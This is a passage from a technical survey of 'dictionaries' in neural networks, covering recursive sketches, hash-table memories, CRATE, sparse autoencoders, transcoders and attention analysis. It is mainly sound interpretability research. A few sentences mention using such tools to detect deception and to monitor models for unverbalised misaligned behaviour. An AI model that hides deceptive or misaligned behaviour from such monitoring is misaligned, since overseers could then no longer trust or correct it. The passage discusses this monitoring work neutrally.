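where the weight $w_i$ measures the importance of the object. Multiplying $s$ by $R_{\mathrm{cat}}^{\top}$ undoes the cat module's rotation and leaves the others scrambled. The result is the cat's attribute vector, multiplied by its weight, plus something that resembles noise. After division by the weight, the error in each attribute is on the order of $1/(w\sqrt d)$ for a sketch of length $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

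The full method is recursive, so the sketch of a cat also contains the sketches of the edges and other parts that led to it. Precision falls with depth. In an example from Ghazi and colleagues, a cat accounts for 50% of the output and an edge accounts for 10% of the cat, so the edge has a weight of 0.05. With a sketch of 10,000 numbers, the error in the edge's attributes, which are at most 1, would be around $0.01/0.05=0.2$.

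Two sketches that share no modules have a dot product close to zero, while two sketches of similar objects have a larger one. Sketches of tigers, for example, should therefore form a cluster. Ghazi and colleagues propose watching for such clusters and training a new module on each, which amounts to adding a concept to the network.

This work involves dictionaries in both senses. A repository of sketches is a searchable store. Each sketch is also a sparse sum, because only a few modules fire at a time, and Ghazi and colleagues prove that a dictionary learning procedure can recover the unknown matrices $R_i$ from enough sketches. Panigrahy (2019), in *How does the Mind store Information?*, makes the link to sparse coding explicit. Ghazi and Wang (2019), in *Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, add that summarising a network's operation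 seems closely related to interpreting it. Interpretability researchers face a harder problem, because the proofs assume known modules and a designed sketch, and Panigrahy concedes that trained networks are "far from having a modular interpretation".

### Hash tables whose buckets are concepts

Panigrahy suggests storing sketches in a table indexed by locality-sensitive hashing. A locality-sensitive hash function tends to put similar keys in the same place in the table, called a bucket, whereas an ordinary hash function scatters them. One version draws random hyperplanes through the origin and records which side of each a vector lies on. With ten hyperplanes, there are 1,024 possible combinations of sides, and each combination is a bucket. Two vectors 8 degrees apart then land in the same bucket about 63% of the time, and two vectors at right angles do so about 0.1% of the time.

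This makes lookup fast, because the system can compute the address from the vector itself without comparing it with every entry. It also makes each bucket a crude concept that contains all the vectors in some region. But the region's boundaries are random, so they can split one concept between buckets or put two concepts in the same bucket. Hashing with these hyperplanes also ignores a vector's length, so it has the same trouble with concentric circles as cosine attention.

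In *Sketch based Memory for Neural Networks*, Panigrahy, Wang and Zaheer (2021) attach a sketch-based memory to every layer of a network. They show theoretically that such a network can solve key-value lookup problems like those in databases, and report benefits in tasks including language modelling and classifying rare kinds of images.

The buckets can also store computations. In *Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture* (Deng, Fryer and colleagues, 2021), each bucket may contain a small trainable network. The system reduces a sketch to its coarse features, hashes them to a bucket, runs the network stored there, and feeds the output back in as a new sketch. When sketches keep arriving at an empty bucket, the system forms a new concept by starting to train a network there. Deng and colleagues call the design a variant of the transformer. The most similar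 design they name is the Switch Transformer, which has several alternative feedforward layers and sends each input to one of them.

Two problems test the modular idea. In the first, a network must judge whether a point satisfies a rule that combines $K$ hyperplanes in 100 dimensions. A single network trained on the final answers fails once $K$ reaches 7, although it has ten times as many hidden units as each module in the modular system. The modular system still performs well up to $K=10$. In the second problem, the network must read five-digit numbers from images, and the modular system reaches 92.0% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the single network.

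These results provide little evidence about hash tables as concept memories, partly because the experiments used a simplified algorithm that chose modules at random instead of by hashing sketches. Unlike the single network, the modular system received labels for the intermediate steps, such as which side of each hyperplane a point was on and where each digit was. It was also given a number identifying each task. The experiments do show that learning the parts first can help a great deal if a teacher already knows the parts. Deng and colleagues list the handling of logic and language as an open weakness.

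### Tables added to a language model

Two years later, a group that again included Panigrahy tested lookup tables in real language models. Baykal, Cutler and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of External Memory in Increasing Predictive Model Capacity*, add a table to a layer $L$, so that the output for a vector $x$ becomes $L(x)+f_i(x)$. The entry $f_i$ is either a small two-layer network or just a constant vector. They compare three ways of choosing the entry:

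- Token-ID lookup uses the identity of the original input token. The word "tiger" retrieves the same entry whatever the context.
- Softmax lookup multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and selects the entry with the highest score.
- Hash lookup applies locality-sensitive hashing to $x$.

The models were the small and base versions of T5, a Google language model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. For each method, Baykal and colleagues report the percentage of correct predictions in pretraining for the best configuration within a limit on table size.

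| Lookup method | T5 Small | T5 Base |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 59.10 | 63.35 |
| Hash | 59.12 | 63.47 |
| Softmax | 59.35 | 63.49 |
| Token-ID | 59.44 | 63.73 |

All the gains are small. Hash lookup, which groups vectors by similarity and so is the closest of the three to a concept memory, adds only 0.02 and 0.12 percentage points. Token-ID lookup adds more, 0.34 and 0.38 points, although it uses no information about the context. The comparison does not favor token-ID lookup, since the best softmax table is twice the permitted size by the paper's own formula. Softmax and hash lookup both did poorly with one constant vector per entry and about 32,000 entries.

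Baykal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on two sentences of equal length that share a fraction $f$ of their tokens. Under token-ID lookup, the probability that a random token retrieves the same entry in both sentences is $f$. In a table with $n$ entries, that probability is about $n^{-O(1-f)}$ for softmax lookup and $n^{-O(\sqrt{1-f})}$ for hash lookup, so both fall as the table grows. But the proof assumes that every token has a random embedding, which makes "cat" no more similar to "kitten" than to "tax", so grouping by similarity has no benefit. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem. It suggests that a large table is easier to use when the address is simple and stable, but it does not rule out that a learned concept address could work.

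In the study, Baykal and colleagues made the most effective use of extra table entries by doubling the length of each token's embedding and letting every layer update only half of the longer vector, alternating between the halves. This raised the base model's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, from 73.56 to 75.80. The extra memory widens each token's vector and is not used to match concepts.

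### CRATE: compression followed by sparse coding

A second research programme reaches a similar two-step layer from a different starting point. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a definition of a good representation and derives a network that moves toward it. The network, CRATE (coding rate transformer), is called a "white box" because every operation in it has a stated mathematical purpose.

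The goal is for token vectors to lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces and to have few nonzero entries. Yu and colleagues measure spread with a coding rate, which estimates how many bits it takes to store the vectors to a precision $\epsilon$. For $N$ token vectors of length $d$, written as the columns of a matrix $Z$, it is

$$R(Z)=\frac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\,Z^{\top}Z\right)$$

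The objective is to maximise

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U_1,\dots,U_K)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

where $R^c$ adds up the coding rates of the tokens after projection onto each of $K$ subspaces, the columns of $U_k$ span the $k$-th subspace, and $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. The tokens should therefore spread out as a whole while remaining compact within each subspace.

Each layer of CRATE takes one approximate optimisation step on this objective, in two halves:

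$$Z^{\ell+1/2}=Z^{\ell}+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z^{\ell})$$

$$Z^{\ell+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(Z^{\ell+1/2}+\eta D^{\top}\big(Z^{\ell+1/2}-DZ^{\ell+1/2}\big)-\eta\lambda\mathbf 1\right)$$

The first half is a form of attention. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)\propto\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\,(U_k^{\top}Z)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\big)$$

Head $k$ projects all the tokens onto subspace $k$ and uses the same projection as query, key and value. It then averages each token with others whose projections are similar. This is a kind of grouping, but unlike the cosine attention of Li and colleagues, it happens separately in each of $K$ learned subspaces.

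The second half replaces the MLP layer with a sparse coding step. The learned matrix $D$ is a dictionary with $d$ columns, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ penalises large amounts. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and $\eta=1$, the output for a token $z$ simplifies to $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\top}z-\lambda\mathbf 1)$. Suppose $z$ consists of 2 units of the first dictionary direction and 0.1 of the second. With $\lambda=0.2$, the output is $(1.8,\,0)$, so the layer drops the small amount and slightly shrinks the large one.

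CRATE's dictionary is thus of the sparse coding kind, and no step retrieves a stored entry. An idealised version of the attention step comes closer to a lookup. For a single noisy token, Yu and colleagues derive a softmax over the $K$ subspaces, where each subspace's score depends on how much of the token lies in it. If the subspaces are the two axes of the plane and the noise has variance 1, the token $(2,\,0.5)$ gets weights of 0.87 and 0.13 and becomes about $(1.73,\,0.07)$. This resembles matching an input to known concepts and returning mainly the best match. CRATE itself replaces the softmax over subspaces with a plain sum, so a high score for one subspace no longer reduces the weight of the others.

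The derivation is also looser than the term "white box" suggests. The approximate gradient step multiplies $Z^\ell$ by a factor below one before adding the attention output, but the resulting layer omits this factor. Without it, for a single token and perpendicular subspaces, the attention step lengthens the token's component in every subspace, which raises $R^c$ instead of lowering it. Other parts of the layer may compensate, so the compression claim depends on measurements of trained networks. Averaging over 1,000 images, Yu and colleagues found that $R^c$ and the number of nonzero entries both fell from layer to layer in most cases, and that untrained networks did not optimise these measures effectively. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning (2026)* repeats this finding. But $R^c$ was measured after each attention step, and a sparse coding step comes between one measurement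 and the next, so the trend does not show that attention causes the compression.

### What followed CRATE

The first CRATE classified images almost as well as a standard vision transformer of about the same size. On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, the version with 22.8 million parameters scored 70.8%, while a vision transformer with 22.1 million parameters scored 72.4%. But CRATE did not scale well, gaining only half a percentage point when enlarged to 77.6 million parameters.

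Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the dictionary was limiting CRATE's accuracy, since an ordinary MLP layer has eight times as many parameters as CRATE's sparse coding step. Their version, CRATE-α, has four times as many dictionary directions as dimensions, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points in their test setup. It also uses a second, separate dictionary to produce the output, which added 2.0 points, and adds the output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, which added another 0.7. These three changes raised the base model's accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%. With smaller image patches, the base and large models reached 83.2% and 85.1%.

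Each of these changes makes the layer more like a standard MLP layer, which also has about four neurons per dimension, output vectors that differ from its input vectors, and a residual connection. The separate output dictionary is especially relevant to the analogy because it lets the layer detect a pattern with one set of directions and add another, which makes the dictionary a set of keys and values.

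The remaining difference is that CRATE-α takes two sparse coding steps where an MLP layer takes one. The second step corrects for overlap between directions. For example, the input $(2.2,\,1.6)$ has the sparse code 1, 0 and 2 in the earlier directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the first step gives the amounts 1.0, 0.7 and 1.2, just as three ReLU neurons would. The second step gives 1.14, 0.57 and 1.22. The middle amount, which should be 0, has started to fall, while the others have risen. With many more steps the amounts would approach 0.875, 0 and 1.875, so two steps only begin the joint adjustment that classical sparse coding performs.

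Language is a harder test for CRATE-α. On a collection of web text, a 120-million-parameter version reached a prediction loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (lower is better). The first CRATE, with 60 million parameters, reached 3.37. Yang and colleagues completed only 55% of the planned training steps for this CRATE-α, so more training might have closed some of the gap to GPT-2.

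Later designs in the same family depart further from the original two-step layer. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes the Token Statistics Transformer, which derives a more efficient form of attention from a related objective. The paper then uses another optimisation method to derive a network made entirely of attention modules. This style of derivation therefore doesn't require a transformer to have a dictionary step. To find out whether trained standard models have anything like one, researchers have to examine the models themselves.

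## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as feature dictionaries

CRATE includes a sparse coding step in every layer. Interpretability researchers instead fit a dictionary to an already trained model without changing the model. They run the model on a large collection of text, record its activation vector at one point in the network, and train a second, much simpler network on the recordings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce the recorded vector from a few dictionary directions. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

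### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer. Researchers call its units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself represents. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with one encoder vector per latent and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$, for example ReLU, sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, by that latent's activation and adds up the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

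$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which is smaller when few latents are active. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets their balance. Training normally fixes the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could halve its activations, double the lengths of its decoder directions, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

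The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They set targets of 80 to 320 active latents per token.

The encoder vectors can differ from the decoder directions, which helps when the directions overlap. In the earlier example, the directions were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the input $(2.2,\,1.6)$ had the sparse code 1, 0 and 2. An SAE with zero biases and the encoder vectors $(1,\,-0.75)$, $(-\tfrac43,\,1)$ and $(0,\,1.25)$ computes that code. But for the input $(0,1)$, which is the second direction itself, it returns 0, 1 and 1.25 instead of 0, 1 and 0. No encoder of this form gets every input right, because the correct amount for the third direction depends on which other direction is present. Training can only find weights that work well on average.

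The penalty also shrinks activations. If an input is 2 units of a single direction and $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest at an activation of 1.5. Later designs therefore choose the active latents in other ways, reviewed in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can use more latents than easy ones.

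### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but its input is the vector $h$ that enters an MLP layer, and its target is the layer's output vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes transcoders as auxiliary models that replace the MLP layers. Each transcoder latent has an input vector and an output vector, as an MLP neuron does. A transcoder is therefore a wider, sparser imitation of the layer's key-value memory, whereas an SAE describes only what a vector contains. According to Zhuo and colleagues, researchers have also found transcoder features more interpretable than SAE features, as the title of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) suggests.

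In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from layer $l'$ can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $l$ is

$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $l'$. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers. For a model with 36 layers, this takes 666 decoder matrices.

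Zhuo and colleagues trained such a transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. It had 32,768 latents per layer, about 1.2 million in total, of which 360 could be active for any token. It left 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A version with a fixed ten active latents per layer left 27.64% unexplained overall, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Even a very large dictionary thus misses a substantial part of what the MLP layers compute, especially in the middle of the network.

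The cross-layer design also departs from how the model works. A neuron writes to the residual stream once, and later MLP layers compute their own outputs from the updated stream. A cross-layer latent can supply part of those later outputs directly. This makes a long chain of computation easier to describe, but a latent need not correspond to any single component of the model.

### Labelling and testing the entries

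Training produces numbered but unlabeled directions. To label a transcoder latent, Hanna and Ameisen look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and at the vocabulary items whose probability its output vector directly raises or lowers. Whole dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the descriptions. A language model then uses each description to predict which new passages, or which marked tokens within them, activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

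A label based on activating text shows only a correlation, so researchers also test features by changing their activations. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the likely noun is "accountant". They found that features for the planned noun were already active at the last word of the prompt. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an" where a model had predicted it correctly, and multiplying them by five raised that probability where a model had failed. Multiplying random active features did not help. The effects were close to zero when the correct article was "a", the more common article.

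When they repeated the test with all the other features held fixed, the effects became much weaker, which suggests that the "accountant" features act largely through intermediate features that promote an article. The tests are good evidence that the directions matter to the model's output, but weaker evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own units, because any direction that overlaps enough with the relevant one would have some effect. The calculation of influence between features also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why attention moved information between positions.

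### The SAE beside the concept table

The table of Li and colleagues and an SAE differ in nearly every part of the lookup.

| | Concept table | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A signature: a matrix that records the equations a concept's points satisfy | A direction of length one, with an encoder vector that detects it |
| Match score | Similarity between a stored signature and the signature of a group of inputs | Dot product of one activation vector with the encoder vector, plus a bias |
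| Entries active at once | Presumably one or a few; no stated rule | Often tens or hundreds |
| Output | The matching concept; no stated use for it | A list of amounts, whose weighted sum approximates the input |
| Time of learning | While the model processes inputs; no stated rule for permanent storage | After the model's training, from recorded activations |
| Use by the model | Part of every layer in a proposed design | None; the model runs without it |

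An SAE encodes each vector separately, with no grouping step. A single vector is enough to activate a latent, whereas a signature needs several points from the same concept. The SAE also gives a graded activation, while the exact signature test only separates members from non-members. Each latent contributes a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to cover a curved concept such as a circle.

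Researchers can replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, but the original model uses neither transcoders nor sparse autoencoders. To claim that a model contains a table of concepts, researchers therefore also need evidence that the dictionary's entries match something the model has stored.

### The early results

The first results gave reason to expect such a match. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric. The SAE latents were far easier to describe, and included ones for DNA sequences and legal language. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) independently reported that SAE latents were more interpretable than directions from other decomposition methods. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et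 al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, and showed that changing a feature's activation could suppress or strengthen the corresponding behaviour.

Some researchers hoped to use SAEs to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which could help establish, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) quote this aim in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and point out that it presupposes a single correct decomposition that SAEs can find.

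### Different runs, different features

To test that assumption, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

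Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design and sum penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. This is far more than we would expect if each run drew its latents at random from a fixed pool of real features. In that case, a 42% overlap between two runs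 would imply a pool of about 78,000 features, and only about 1% of a run's latents would lack a match in all eight other runs. Some features evidently turn up in almost every run, while the rest either come from a much larger pool or reflect arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses.

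### Splitting and absorption

The entries also change with dictionary size. One latent in a small SAE may become several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". This split is mostly harmless, because a person can still recognise both latents and combine them.

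Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one latent appeared to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with s" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so the model had been using the first-letter information in that latent.

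The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length one, and the input is $p+c$. Two separate latents reconstruct the input with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "starts with s" latent stays off whenever the "short" latent fires. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

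They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. An SAE can therefore be unreliable for checking whether a concept is present, which matters most for concepts such as deception, where missing a case could do serious harm. The signatures of Li and colleagues would not have this fault, because the members of a narrow concept still satisfy the equations of the broader one. But both approaches fail when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate such features. Repeated intersection cannot separate them either.

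### Good scores without the right features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery), though it explained about 67% of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

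Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations while restricting their encoder or decoder vectors to random values, or to the neighbourhood of random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The neighbourhood restriction is fairly loose. It requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Even so, the small gaps show that these benchmarks can barely distinguish well-placed directions from poorly placed ones.

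A related test randomises the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the randomised models' activations and scored 100 latents per SAE. The auto-interpretability scores were often close to those for the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance.

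A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Their result leaves open whether SAEs find learned features in trained models, but it shows that an easily described latent may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. A high average score is therefore not evidence of a learned table of concepts.

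### Simple baselines and the case for discovery

SAEs have also done poorly in direct comparisons with simpler methods. Wu and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on it. They found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and noisy labels. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations. Ye and colleagues summarise the literature as showing no clear advantage for SAEs on downstream tasks. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, no SAE latent matched an ordinary linear probe.

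The steering result remains in dispute. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) discusses a reply to AxBench titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. How well steering works may depend heavily on the choice of latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

Other replies change the design of the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the general features in the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the input without the specific features that might absorb them. In the artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues, recovery shifted slightly toward features of medium frequency, but these SAEs missed some of the most common ones. Archetypal SAEs tie the dictionary directions to the training data so that separate runs agree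 more closely. TopK was the most successful design in the artificial test but was less stable than ReLU in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose, so a design that does better on one problem can do worse on another.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends the narrower use described in its title. A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception. With those it can be hard to outperform, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. An SAE needs no labels, and its dictionary can be incomplete and vary between runs and still help researchers discover concepts, provided that they check each interesting entry by other means. This is a convincing case for using SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but making it means giving up the claim that the dictionary entries are the features the model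 itself uses.

### How research teams see dictionaries in late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete decomposition as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where progress can be measured. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. That work includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words and investigating its causes.

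Researchers still develop dictionaries despite both shifts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes SAEs as "a valuable tool" and introduces a new variant, and Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, released their cross-layer transcoder in November. But dictionaries now compete with other ways of reading activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use an autoencoder with text in place of a dictionary. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and another reconstructs the activation from the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use a single linear map to read out the concepts at each layer.

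Some researchers now question whether a second network is necessary. Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the model's own neurons are legible enough to study directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) develops the same position. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as trained methods do, and requires no dictionary training.

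## Does trained attention group inputs by concept?

In the layer that Li, Meka and colleagues designed, attention selects the stored vectors most similar to the current input. A trained attention head also compares vectors, but its learned weights can let it measure many things besides similarity.

### What a trained head compares

Before scaling and softmax, the score that a head gives position $j$ when it updates position $i$ is

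$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the query and key matrices affect the attention pattern only through their product. If $W_{QK}$ were the identity matrix and all vectors had the same length, the head would rank positions by cosine similarity. But a trained $W_{QK}$ need not resemble the identity, or even be symmetric.

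Suppose that the first of two dimensions marks first names, the second marks titles such as "Aunt", and the only nonzero entry of $W_{QK}$ is a 3 that links a name on the query side to a title on the key side. The vector for "Sally", $(1,0)$, then gives a score of 3 to "Aunt", $(0,1)$, and a score of 0 to itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.95 and 0.05, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0. If "Aunt" is the query and "Sally" is the key, the score is 0. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for first names at the query position matched features for titles at the key position.

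A head can even favour things that do not belong together. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, a head in the same model attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices, the average was −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for foreign cities. This explains only part of what the head does, since many of its strongest examples in ordinary text do not fit the pattern.

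Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the comparison between two tokens also depend on their positions, so a head can favour the previous token whatever it is. Grouping by similarity is therefore one of many things attention could learn.

### Merging the pieces of a word

The best evidence that trained attention gathers the parts of a concept comes from words that the tokenizer splits. "Unhappiness", for example, may reach the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". Researchers call the process of recovering the whole word detokenisation.

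Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model can tell multi-token words from nonsense. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens from 10,000 multi-token English words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using Llama2-7B's vector at the last token reached 89% accuracy at layer 13 of 32. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

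Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last fragment with the model's vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. For words without their own token, which can't be matched to a vocabulary entry, they inserted the last token's vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. The model succeeded for up to 64% of these words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6% it failed with vectors from every layer.

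Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the one before it in the first two or three layers, much more than single-token words attended to their preceding token. In later layers, this attention fell by up to 90%, to below the level for single-token words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested whether the merging depends on attention weights, which examining the weights alone cannot show. They used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They paired words with the same second fragment, such as "po" + "or", which Llama2-7B merges well, and "err" + "or", which it merges badly. Copying the output of the model's second attention layer from the good run into the bad one moved the result closer to the good run's word, closing 53% of the gap in similarity on average. The same intervention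 on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6% on a comparable measure.

However, attention contributes only a little information from the first fragment. Three heads account for most of the effect, and the vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the whole word's embedding. For word pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the following MLP layer closed 53%. The MLP layer thus combines the information from the first fragment with the second fragment. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in all 12 models they tested, though models with learned absolute position embeddings needed more layers than those with rotary embeddings. They could study only words that also exist as single tokens.

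This resembles the analogy's two steps, but it is unclear whether the second step is a lookup. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from a "soft" lexicon in the MLP weights. In an experiment on words with common suffixes, they removed the MLP updates that pointed to the whole word, and the rate at which the word emerged fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval because scaling the MLP layer's output changed the result smoothly, with no threshold. That test seems weak because they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, and scaling down a vector fetched from a table would also reduce its effect smoothly.

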